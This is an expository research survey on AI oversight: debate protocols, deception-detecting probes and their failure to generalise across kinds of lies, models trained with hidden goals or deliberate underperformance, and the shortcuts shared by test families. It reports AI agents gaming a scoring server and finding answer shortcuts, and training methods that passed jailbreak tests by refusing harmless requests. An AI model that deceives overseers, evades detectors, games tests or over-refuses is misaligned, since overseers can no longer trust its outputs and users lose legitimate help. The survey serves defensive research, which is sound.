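In debates about a text hidden from the overseer, a small change to the rules can remove one way to deceive and leave the rest. In the QuALITY experiment by Khan and colleagues, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters marked their quotations from the story. A program labelled each quotation verified if it matched the text exactly, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and unverified if it did not. The program did not check anything outside the marked quotations. Kenton and colleagues adopted this system and told the overseer not to trust any unverified quotation, including text in ordinary quotation marks.

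Suppose that in the hidden text, inspectors approve a bridge in March and withdraw their approval in June. The question is whether the bridge had approval when it flooded in July. A debater arguing that it did might invent a sentence in which the inspectors renew their approval. The checker would label that sentence as unverified, and the overseer would know to ignore it. But the debater could also quote the genuine sentence about March and say in its own words that the approval was still in force. The checker would verify the quotation but leave the claim unchecked.

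The remaining defence against selective quotation is the other debater, which has read the same text and can quote the sentence about June. In consultancy there is no other debater, so the overseer would have to think to ask whether anything changed after March. So although the checker removes the same option from both protocols, selective quotation should be a bigger problem for consultancy.

A quotation also can't show that something is absent. If the right answer is that the inspectors never visited the bridge, the honest debater has no passage to quote, and the overseer can't tell whether that is because the debater is right or because it is wrong.

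This suggests a way to build a held-out family from the original stories. Suppose debate did well on QuALITY, possibly only because overseers ignored whichever debater had unverified quotations. A distinct family would consist of questions on which a genuine passage, read alone, supports the wrong answer. Both debaters' quotations would then pass the check, so accuracy should fall sharply if overseers had been relying on it. Another collection of stories wouldn't test for that reliance. Questions whose answers depend on something being absent from the story would make a further family, but a failure on them would be harder to interpret because the honest debater would also lack its best evidence.

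### Holding out a type of lie

There is more evidence on how the kind of deception matters when the overseer is a *lie detector*, a program that scores how likely a model's statement is to be a lie. Many detectors are *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Probes take little compute to train, so researchers can train hundreds and test each on many kinds of lie, which they couldn't do with people.

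Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an *AUC*, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. A detector with an AUC below 0.5 tends to rate honest answers as more suspicious than lies.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a simple probe to tell whether a model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive. They gave the model the same factual statement as its own response after each instruction. They cut off the end of each response, leaving text such as "The blue whale is the", which didn't show whether the statement would be true. The probe therefore had to rely on whatever the instruction had changed inside the model.

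They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the dataset of facts, and the layer and part of the response each probe read. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, and the dataset explained 2.5%. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

This is somewhat weaker support than it appears for the view that a change of subject matters much less than a change in the kind of deception. How much variance a factor explains depends on how widely the researchers vary it, and all the datasets consisted of short factual statements, while the instructions ranged from white lies to forgery. The comparison also concerns the facts used to train the probes, not those used to test them. Still, a team that tried to make its detector more general by adding facts about history to facts about animals would have wasted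 most of its effort.

Natarajan and colleagues then asked whether one probe could detect every kind of deception. They wrote instructions for 16 types taken from a 1991 book on human performance, and tested the resulting probes on ten existing datasets of model responses.

| Probe | Mean AUC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with a general instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
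| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after the fact | 0.797 |

The last figure is too high because the researchers picked the best of many probes using the same data they scored them on, so the choice partly reflects luck. To check this, they chose a probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance, so most of the pattern is unlikely to be luck.

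Scores varied widely between datasets around these averages. The baseline probe scored 0.984 on a dataset where the model tries to convince someone of a falsehood, but only 0.374 on one where a role puts the model under pressure to deny known facts. The best-matched probe raised the second score to 0.697. The baseline's 0.374 is worse than guessing, and one example from that dataset may explain why. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson and admits that the company knew about a fault. The baseline probe flagged this honest answer as deceptive, perhaps because it had learned to detect a model departing from its assigned role.

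Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the lies were not inherently hard to detect. The difficulty was in getting a detector trained on one kind of lie to work on another, which a test on familiar data would miss.

### A human list of lies is an imperfect guide

Natarajan and colleagues generated a dataset for each of the 16 types of deception. If the types were the right way to divide up deception, each probe should do best on its own type, but the matched probe ranked in the top three for only 8 of the 16. The labels do carry information, since chance would give about three and the matched probe beat the baseline on 12 types. Someone who relied on the labels to choose a detector would still often choose badly.

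The probes' scores fell into unexpected groups. The probes for forgery, white lies, evasion, exaggeration, false alarms and tricks all gave very similar scores. The probe for counterfeiting was in a group of its own, though most people would expect it to be similar to the one for forgery. For a detector of this kind, white lies may therefore be nearly the same test as forgery, and counterfeiting a different one. These groups come from one small model, and another model could easily group the types differently.

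Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, held out whole types of lie. They got open-weight models to contradict themselves in 12 settings, such as flattering the user, denying an ability, or giving a false explanation for an answer. Then they trained Gemma 3 models on half of the types to say whether a transcript contained a lie, and tested them on the other half. AUC on the types used in training rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the untrained model, and training on more types didn't help.

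Transfer depended more on how similar two settings looked than on the researchers' categories. Detectors trained on a model denying that it could interpret ASCII art did fairly well on a model pretending to be bad at chess, perhaps because both involve claiming or feigning inability. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught underperformance. A team that trained on factual lies and held out flattery and role-play would not have discovered this.

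The much larger Qwen3-235B, by contrast, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without any training when it was given the transcript and simply asked whether it contained a lie. Some of the transcripts made this easy because they included an explicit instruction to lie. Still, the difference suggests that the same type of lie can be much harder for a narrow detector to catch than for a capable reader.

Hopkins and colleagues also point out that a lie detector scores only assertions, and that a model can conceal much without asserting anything false. Even a detector that handled all their types would miss most of the omissions in a risk report.

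### Proving that a model believes otherwise

About a quarter of the labels in that study changed when a stronger model reviewed them with full information, because of a problem that affects all research on lie detection. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Experimenters can use the ground truth to establish that a statement is false, but not whether the model knew it.

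*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to evaluate a detector of *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. It describes three ways an apparent example can turn out not to be strategic deception.

Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex, as when a stick insect misleads predators without planning to. Similarly, a developer could train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model would probably be producing a learned response without trying to make Alice believe anything.

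A model that says something false may also be playing a part. In one widely used test, the model plays an agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering expression, as a novelist would. The benchmark counts this as dishonesty, although an actor who says false lines on stage isn't deceiving anyone.

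Finally, the prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think Gemini's belief about its own identity may have changed, in which case its answer was sincere. But inviting the model to stop role-playing usually made it drop the characters from the White House test and similar scenarios.

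Ignoring intentions and looking only for statements the model believes to be false makes lies easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. The model's written reasoning can help if it states the truth and a plan to deny it. However, a test built only from such cases can't show whether a detector also catches lies the model hasn't spelled out in its reasoning. Researchers can also train a false belief into a model, but they then face the same problem of establishing whether the model believes it.

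We often infer the beliefs of people and animals from their actions. A person who says the ice is safe and then walks around the lake probably doesn't believe it. A chatbot that only talks gives us much less evidence, because the evidence against one statement is usually another statement. Smith and colleagues suggest that systems that act in the world may provide clearer cases, though real behaviour also tends to have more possible explanations.

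Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

1. The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a search the model has just run.
2. The model says it reliably when nothing pushes it the other way, and contradicts it only under pressure.
3. The model could not have done well in training without taking it to be true.

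One of their tests of the second kind first required a model to give the same answer to an exam question ten times out of ten. They then added a note saying that the answer key gave a different letter. They counted it as a lie if the model switched and then said, in a follow-up answer, that it would have chosen the new letter without the note. Smith and colleagues' worry doesn't entirely go away, because the prompts still have to be similar enough that the note changes only the pressure on the model and not its belief.

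With the first kind of evidence, the contradicting fact is in the conversation, so any careful reader can find it. With the other two kinds, the transcript may contain no sign of the deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two trained models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so only its denial was a lie. An overseer that reads only the denials can't tell which model is lying, however capable it is.

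### Prompted lies and trained lies

In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to solve the belief problem well enough to compare two sources of lying. In the prompted condition, they took trivia questions that a model could answer correctly and used 64 prompts to make it lie, with motives ranging from pressure to direct orders. They ran this condition on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters.

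In the trained condition, the researchers built 13 models with hidden behaviours. They gave an ordinary model a prompt describing the behaviour, made small corrections to its responses, and trained the model on the results without the prompt. One of these models believed that the user was a woman and denied knowing the user's gender. Another did badly on maths questions in English, but not in other languages, and denied it.

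To check that the models held these beliefs, Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose written reasoning mentioned them. They also tested the models in new situations. For example, when a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, a model trained to hold a belief about gender used feminine forms. On new tasks like this, such models acted on the belief in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. This is better evidence than there was for most earlier trained models, judging by the researchers' survey of seven groups of them.

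Three of the four detectors did not read the reasoning. Their median balanced accuracy fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies to between 0.50 and 0.65 on trained ones, where 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
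| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a strong model that read the reasoning as well as the answer, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. That score overstates how well it detects lies, because Cooney and colleagues had selected the lies by looking for evidence of them in the reasoning. They describe this as a general circularity, since researchers can prove that a model believes something other than what it says only if they already have some way of detecting the lie. Their tests therefore leave out the lies that nobody can detect.

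Part of the fall came from poor calibration. The probe on the answer had an AUC of 0.75 on trained lies, so its scores still partly distinguished lies from honest answers. But the researchers had set its cut-off using ordinary chatbot answers, and this cut-off no longer separated the two well. A developer could recalibrate it with a few known lies of the new kind. For lies nobody has examples of, balanced accuracy is a more realistic figure than AUC.

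Training may not be the only reason the trained models' lies were harder to detect, because the prompted models gave wrong answers to trivia questions while the trained ones denied things about themselves. To separate the two effects, Cooney and colleagues went back to the gender models and produced the same behaviour with a prompt alone. The probe on the answer and the unrelated-questions classifier still did badly, so the change in what the model lied about was enough to make them fail. The probe on "did you lie?" scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the trained models probably did come from the training.

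Newer probes have done better on trained lies. In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on seven of these trained models and an eighth of their own. They had trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 families, in which a reader could nearly always tell from the conversation whether the model was lying. This training also helped the probes detect many lies that a reader could not identify that way. The AUCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for the maths model.

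Hopkins and colleagues had found no benefit from adding more types of lie. Much of the improvement that Hollinsworth and colleagues found may have come from asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, or from which denials they included, rather than from their much larger collection or more powerful probes. A far simpler method did just as well as their main probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908. It added the question and compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor could recognise in the written reasoning, so the selection problem applies here as well.

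The weak result on the maths model is hard to interpret. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the label was wrong rather than the probe, because the model may not believe it underperforms when the conversation contains no maths. After they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, AUC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, and a separate method of reading the model's activations supports it. Explanations of this kind should always need such independent support. Without it, researchers could dismiss any missed lie by saying that the model must have believed it, and no test could show that a detector had failed.

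The same point is clearer in the researchers' own model, which they trained to steer business customers towards an invented cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, while treating free users normally. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, with false alarms on 2% of honest answers. When the model denied the same goal to free users, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the model has no such goal in the free setting, so the denial is true there. If so, an auditor who tested only the free version would have found no deception, even with an excellent detector.

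### Lies nobody asked for

Prompted lies may have another weakness as a test, because someone tells the model to lie, or comes close to it, whereas a dangerous system would lie for its own reasons. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. In the instructed condition, the model received instructions to be honest, state falsehoods or leave things out. In the spontaneous condition, the prompt only described a situation in which deception would be advantageous.

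Probes trained on spontaneous lies reached a balanced accuracy of 0.980 on instructed lies, while probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.893 on spontaneous ones. Some of this difference arises because spontaneous lies are harder to detect in general, since even probes trained on them reached only 0.934. After accounting for that, the two kinds of training transfer almost equally well when the probe only has to distinguish lies from honest answers.

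The asymmetry is much bigger when probes must identify the type of lie. Luikham trained other probes to classify responses as fabrication, omission or honesty. Probes trained on instructed lies correctly classified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, when guessing would give 33%. Probes trained on spontaneous lies correctly classified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. The same two families can therefore make a hard test or an easy one, depending on which is held out. A team that trains on instructed lies should hold out spontaneous ones, but a team that trains on spontaneous lies will learn little from passing a test on instructed ones.

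This is one study of one fairly old model. The two conditions were also labeled differently, with the instruction determining the label for instructed lies and another model judging the spontaneous ones. Luikham suggests that these noisier labels may themselves have made the spontaneous probes more general. The study had to drop a third category, true but misleading statements, because the model rarely produced them spontaneously. Shi and colleagues found that almost no benchmark covers this category, perhaps partly for the same reason.

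### Which differences matter to which overseer

Nearly all debate and consultancy experiments use instructed deception, because the experimenter assigns a copy of the model to the wrong answer. Luikham's results concern detectors that read activations, so they don't by themselves cast doubt on these experiments. For an overseer who reads a transcript, the source of a lie matters only if it changes what the system writes. It might well do so, because a system lying for its own reasons could choose which questions to lie about, while an assigned debater has to defend the wrong answer even where the truth is obvious. But this is a conjecture about text, and measurements of activations can't settle it.

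There is now fairly good evidence that the kind of deception matters for detectors that read activations. Changing what the model lies about has been enough to make a working detector fail, and so has moving from prompted lies to trained ones. A developer who plans to rely on such a detector should hold out both kinds of change, separately where possible, and expect the results to go out of date as detectors improve.

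For overseers that read text, the best-supported difference between task families is whether the text they can read contains evidence of the lie. An overseer can catch a claim that contradicts a search result by reading carefully, but it can't detect a denial of a hidden goal without further information. The system's reasoning can provide that information if the reasoning is honest. Testing the overseer on more lies that contradict the conversation doesn't measure how well it detects lies that the conversation gives no evidence of.

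None of these detector experiments tested people, and the case for treating selective quotation or omission as a separate test for human overseers still rests mostly on what the task's rules allow. I expect the distinction to hold up, but someone should measure it. The same goes for lies about how to weigh evidence. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, a blog post by the open-source AI research group about a lie-detection contest, notes that the lies in the contest often concerned facts a judge could check. While using AI agents for their own research, the researchers noticed that an agent could also mislead through a judgement call, and they doubt that a weaker judge would catch it.

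## Measuring whether two families differ, and finding the shortcuts they share

Researchers should use data to check whether a proposed family, such as lies about how to weigh evidence, differs from the tasks they have already used, because people are bad at guessing this, as most would be with forgery and counterfeiting. They can tabulate transfer between families, compare how methods rank on each, measure the distance between datasets, or try a simple shortcut on both. These checks measure different things, so their results can conflict.

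### Transfer tables

To build a transfer table, a researcher trains a separate copy of a method on each family and tests every copy on every family. The rows are the training families, the columns are the test families, and the diagonal holds each copy's score on the family it was trained on. If a protocol has nothing to train, a researcher could instead choose the number of rounds and the instructions using one family, then score the protocol with those settings on the others.

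The fair comparison is down a column, between detectors trained on different families and tested on the same one. Suppose a detector trained on factual lies scores 90% on factual lies and 60% on flattery. If a detector trained on flattery also scores only 62% on flattery, the drop is because flattery is harder to detect, not because the first detector failed to transfer. Some families are also better to learn from than others. *Generalization Can Emerge in Tabular Foundation Models From a Single Table* (2025) tested 88 pretrained models on 107 datasets. If subject area mattered, models should have done best on datasets from the area they were trained on. Instead, training data from some areas was good for almost everything, and data from others was not. So a low score in one cell may only mean that the training family was a poor one to learn from.

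Transfer can also be much better in one direction than the other, sometimes because of how the datasets were built. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) tests whether a pattern in a model's activations that is associated with false claims in one dataset also identifies them in two others. When the pattern came from a dataset whose claims depend heavily on retrieved documents, accuracy on one of the others dropped by up to 20%. The paper attributes such differences largely to this dependence on documents and to the balance of true and false claims.

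Whether a probe transfers between families may depend on the layer it is trained on. Luikham trained probes on prompts that instructed a model to deceive and tested them on spontaneous responses. They scored 0.50, which is chance, at layers 20 and 25, and 0.87 at layer 35. A researcher who tested only layer 20 would have concluded that probes don't transfer from instructed to spontaneous responses, although probes trained on spontaneous responses scored 0.87 on instructed ones at that layer.

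*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) checks for this problem. Probes for one kind of deception had failed on other kinds, so the researchers tried the layer that worked best for the new kind. The scores didn't improve, which suggests that the families differed for these probes. One probe scored 0.298 even at the better layer, well below chance. The two families in that case were still related, because whatever the probe had learned to associate with lying was more common in the second family's honest answers than in its deceptive ones.

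High scores can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography, science or history detected lies about the other two subjects perfectly (AUC 1.000) in all six transfers. But every lie followed the same template, and the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. They suggest training on one format of deception and testing on another. These results are good evidence that the three subjects are the same test for this probe, but they don't establish that it detects lying.

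### Whether methods keep their ranking

If the same methods do best on two task families, the families might be testing the same thing, or they might have little in common. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) compares how algorithms rank on randomly generated prediction tasks and on clinically meaningful ones. The rankings were largely the same, and they mostly held across two datasets. Some algorithms do better than others on nearly every task. The researchers conclude that random tasks are good enough for a first comparison of algorithms, but not for deciding whether one is ready for use.

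Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, remove this general quality before comparing test sets. They follow a language model through fine-tuning and measure its performance on ordinary test data and on several shifted test sets. They then calculate partial correlations. For shifted sets A and B and ordinary performance I, the standard formula is:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AI × r_BI) / √[(1 − r_AI²) × (1 − r_BI²)]

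Suppose scores on A and B correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.9 with ordinary performance. The partial correlation between A and B, controlling for ordinary performance, is then (0.8 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05. The agreement between A and B came entirely from the model getting better in general.

Boglioni and colleagues found no overall pattern in the real data. Whether two test sets were positively or negatively related depended strongly on which model they analysed. A researcher who finds that two families are near-duplicates for one overseer would therefore have to repeat the check for each new one.

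A changed ranking is more informative than a stable one, because at least one method must depend on something that differs between the families. But rankings don't show how well any method works. Five protocols could keep the same order on a new family while all accepting most of the wrong answers.

### Distance between datasets

A model may have seen plenty of data that closely resembles a held-out group, even if it never trained on that group. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) examined this with over 700 held-out tasks. The models mainly predicted a material's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. For each task, the team removed one group from training, such as every compound containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry, and tested on that group.

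Most of these tests were easy. On one database, a neural network designed for crystals had an R² (the share of variance it explained) above 0.95 in 85% of the tasks that removed an element. A much simpler model made of decision trees did so in 68%. The bad failures were mainly on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Tasks that removed a type of symmetry were easier still, probably because a slight distortion can move a cubic crystal into another symmetry class. A training set with no cubic crystals can therefore contain near copies of them.

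To see which tests were really new, Li and colleagues took the features a model uses to represent each material and compressed them to two dimensions. They then estimated how densely the training materials surrounded each test material, and counted it as inside the training domain if the density was above a threshold.

| Group left out of training | Inside the training domain | Result |
|---|---|---|
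| Structures with five or more elements | 92% | Smaller errors than on ordinary test data |
| Elements in the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% | Good |
| Magnesium | 76% | Much worse outside the domain than inside |
| Oxygen | 13% | R² above 0.9 inside the domain, near 0 outside |

Other researchers had called success on structures with five or more elements an emergent ability of large models. According to this analysis, the models were mostly interpolating between materials in their training data.

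The team's conclusions about scale would also have depended on the choice of test. More training data reduced errors inside the domain but helped little or did harm outside it. In one case, the error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million structures. Model rankings depended on the test too. Models kept their usual order when the team removed a type of symmetry, but on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, first or second place went to a random forest, one of the weaker models on ordinary data.

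Distance predicted error only on average, and some materials in well-covered regions still had large errors. Similarly, in *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026), the unfamiliar programming problems that models solved were on average closer to their training data than the ones they failed.

For oversight, the more serious limitation is that a distance depends on which features someone chose to measure. A science question that asks for a wrong answer closely resembles an ordinary science question in most respects, yet the Python-trained reward model in GENIES failed on the former. Translating a question into Finnish changes its text greatly but may not change what the overseer has to do.

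### How far apart are maths, code and knowledge?

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, measured differences in reasoning instead of subject matter. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 problems in maths, code and "knowledge-intensive" areas such as law, finance and medicine. GPT-4o then labelled each step of the reasoning with one of eight types, such as planning, carrying out a calculation, considering cases or checking. The distance between two areas is the Jeffreys divergence:

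distance = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of steps of type i in one area and qᵢ is the share in the other. Identical mixtures are at distance 0. If there were only two types of step and one area used them equally, then with natural logarithms an area with a 70:30 mixture would be at a distance of 0.17 from it, and one with an 87:13 mixture would be at 0.70.

Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, each on 40,000 problems from one area, and tested them on all three. This makes it possible to compare distance with transfer:

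| Pair | Distance | Transfer one way | Transfer the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and code | 0.18 | Maths to code: gain | Code to maths: weaker and less consistent |
| Maths and knowledge | 0.29 | Maths to knowledge: loss | Knowledge to maths: gain |
| Code and knowledge | 0.69 | Code to knowledge: loss | Knowledge to code: no clear loss |

The distances roughly match the researchers' view that maths and code call for similar, highly structured reasoning. But transfer between maths and knowledge depends on the direction, which no symmetric measure, including this distance, could have predicted. Someone who developed a method on knowledge questions and held out maths would have run an easier test than someone who did the reverse.

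"Knowledge" may not be one family. Training on knowledge data made the model worse at knowledge questions overall, and an existing model trained on finance did worse on medicine, law and checking facts in tables. The average distance between two datasets within the knowledge area was 0.19, slightly more than the 0.18 between maths and code. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Hu and colleagues pooled the datasets before comparing areas, which hides some of the variation. It still suggests that these familiar labels are a poor guide to which tasks belong together.

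All the reasoning came from one model, Claude, so the distances partly reflect how it writes. They are also based on how a model solves problems, and an overseer judging the same answers might go through quite different steps.

### Weak-to-strong training on chat, chess, maths and code

An early set of task types for weak-to-strong training shows what a real difference can look like. In 2023, Burns and colleagues used 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and a reward-modelling task that required predicting which ChatGPT responses people preferred. When they simply trained the strong model on the weak teacher's labels, the results differed a great deal:

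| Task type | Typical PGR from simple training | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 for small gaps | Training a series of models of increasing size |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 0.1, rarely above 0.2 | Extra training on the text without labels |

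The ranking of methods changed as well as the scores. Training through a series of intermediate models helped clearly on chess, a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues sensibly explain that on chess, PGR fell as the gap between teacher and student widened, so several small steps worked better than one large one. PGR didn't fall like this on the other tasks, so there was less to gain from taking smaller steps. A team that had developed this method on chess could have predicted the disappointing results by measuring how PGR varied with the gap on each new task.

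The same approach helps with the more recent results of Wen and colleagues, whose AI agents searched for weak-to-strong methods on chat preferences. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat and kept nearly all of that on maths, but only about half on coding. According to Anthropic, the second-best method reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding.

Wen and colleagues attribute this to the second method's heavy reliance on the strong model's judgments before any training, which were much weaker on code than on maths. Those judgments were still good enough for the method on maths, even though the subject was new, but not on code.

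Their unsuccessful trial on chat preferences with a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, fits this explanation, with a gain of only 0.5 points. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preference between the two responses. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, since they only asked for an immediate choice between A and B.

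So one method worked on a new subject, and another failed on a familiar one. In both failures, the untrained student gave a weak signal. This is a good hypothesis for the cause, but it isn't established because nobody varied the signal while holding the task constant. A better prompt for the coding task could test it. If the prompt made the untrained student's judgments more accurate and the second method then began to work, the explanation would be much more convincing.

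Anthropic's announcement calls the method used in the production trial the agents' "most effective" one, but the technical post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on chat. If the technical post is right, the trial isn't evidence against the method that scored 0.97.

These results also fit poorly with the distances between types of reasoning. Maths and code were the closest pair in *Breaking Barriers*, but in these results the best method's PGR halved between them and the second method failed. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. Similar reasoning steps in maths and code don't guarantee that what a particular method relies on will be present in both.

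### Trying a shortcut on both families

The most direct check is to write down a suspected shortcut, apply it to both families without any other knowledge of the answers, and see how it scores. If it does well on both, testing on either family can't rule out that the method under test uses the shortcut, but this doesn't prove that it does.

Wen and colleagues' agents found shortcuts of this kind in the maths and coding data. In the maths task, they had to judge whether a proposed solution was right. They noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so they could label solutions by counting answers. In the coding task, they had to judge programs, which the team had collected from several language models so that no single model's style would dominate. This variety made another shortcut possible, because the agents worked out how to group the programs by the model that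 probably wrote them and which groups contained more correct programs.

Both datasets came with a second test set that was meant to be different. The maths set used questions from the AIME, a well-known competition, and the coding set used harder problems from the same collection. Methods that exploited patterns in the data passed these tests too, presumably because the proposed answers still had the same patterns.

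The remedy is to choose data so that the shortcut no longer predicts which answers are right. Researchers could select maths problems so that the most frequent answer is wrong half the time. Counting answers would then be useless, even on problems from the original source. For coding, they could include equal numbers of right and wrong programs from each model. The team had already balanced right and wrong answers at every difficulty level so that difficulty alone couldn't predict the label.

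Some shortcuts come from the scoring rather than the tasks. The agents used their unlimited submissions to change one prediction at a time and learn the right label from the change in PGR. This trick would work as well on law or chess as on chat if the same server scored them. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the tests.

This check only covers shortcuts that someone has thought of. None of the researchers had predicted these, but the agents found them. A team could therefore have agents look for high scores on a proposed family *without* using the weak teacher, then fix any shortcuts the agents find before using the family as a test. The agents' whole search on chat cost about $18,000, so a shorter search for shortcuts seems affordable. It wouldn't find every shortcut, but it is a more practical way to deal with unknown rivals than just adding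 subjects.

### Another benchmark for the same failure

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. They held out another benchmark for the same failure, whereas Wen and colleagues had held out other subjects.

For *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing, the held-out benchmark used a new setting, with the model acting as an agent with tools. For power-seeking, the held-out benchmark used unseen games from a collection the agents had already worked on. The team deliberately kept the underlying mechanism the same. For example, it regards lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so it didn't use one to test a fix for the other.

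The highest-scoring method for each failure beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark in all ten cases. This is good evidence that the fixes weren't tied to particular benchmarks, but much weaker evidence that a model that no longer lies under pressure will also stop lying when it has other reasons to.

Even so, a second benchmark for the same failure can be a demanding test. The agents normally worked on three to five benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, its figures were −11.9% and 2.0%. Three teams that each worked on a single benchmark for *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests) all made progress on their own benchmark, but their winning methods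 brought almost no average improvement on the others. If benchmarks with the same label can differ this much, the label is not a good reason to treat them as one family.

In the jailbreak experiment, refusing more was also a shortcut that benchmarks of harmful requests could easily share. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap on one benchmark and 95.2% on another, while the accepted ones closed 28.6% and 43.1%. A model that refused everything would pass every test made up of harmful requests. Harmless requests are the distinct family here because excessive caution and good judgment lead to different behaviour on them.

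### Families that only look different

Families often look more different than they are because researchers made them in the same way. This may have happened in GENIES, where ChatGPT wrote responses for most of the datasets. The coding shortcut shows that using several models to write the answers is not enough to prevent this. Each model also needs to contribute right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

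Wrong answers that a model wrote on purpose can create the same problem. A simple check is to replace those in one family with mistakes that models made while trying to answer correctly. If accuracy falls sharply on the same questions, it probably depended on how the wrong answers were made.

Two families can also share a shortcut if the model has seen both before. A model that has memorised the answers to a history test and a chemistry test will pass both, so changing the subject does not guard against memorisation. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) studies what an evaluator can learn when the test questions may have been in the training data.

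The answer is discouraging in general. Imagine one model that knows a subject and another that has memorised the test and guesses at everything else. They give the same answers on the test, so an evaluator who looks only at those answers can't tell them apart. Talwar proves that, trivial cases aside, accurate evaluation under these conditions is possible only if a small number of questions accounts for nearly all of what the model will face. The condition uses a sequence of numbers a₁, a₂ and so on. For every t, there must be a set of at most t questions such that:

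P(a question falls outside the set) ≤ a_t

An evaluation is easier when it takes fewer questions to make a_t small. Suppose 200 questions make up 95% of what passengers ask a transit company's chatbot. An evaluator who tests those 200 and weights each by its frequency will know the chatbot's overall accuracy to within five percentage points. It doesn't matter whether the chatbot memorised the answers, because passengers will ask the same questions.

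In most oversight tasks, by contrast, memorised examples reveal little about new ones, because two research reports or two large programs are rarely the same. The usual solution to memorisation is to write new questions after the model's training has ended. With regard to memorisation, these form a distinct family even if they cover the same subject as the old ones.

An evaluator can use new questions even when nobody knows the answers, if the right answers must obey a known rule, by checking whether the model's answers are consistent with one another. For example, if a function f is known to be linear, f(x) must equal f(x + r) − f(r) for every r, so the evaluator can test a suspicious answer at x by asking about other points. Few tasks in AI oversight have this kind of structure. A rough equivalent for multiple-choice questions is to shuffle the options, and Talwar cites work in which this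 noticeably lowered models' scores.

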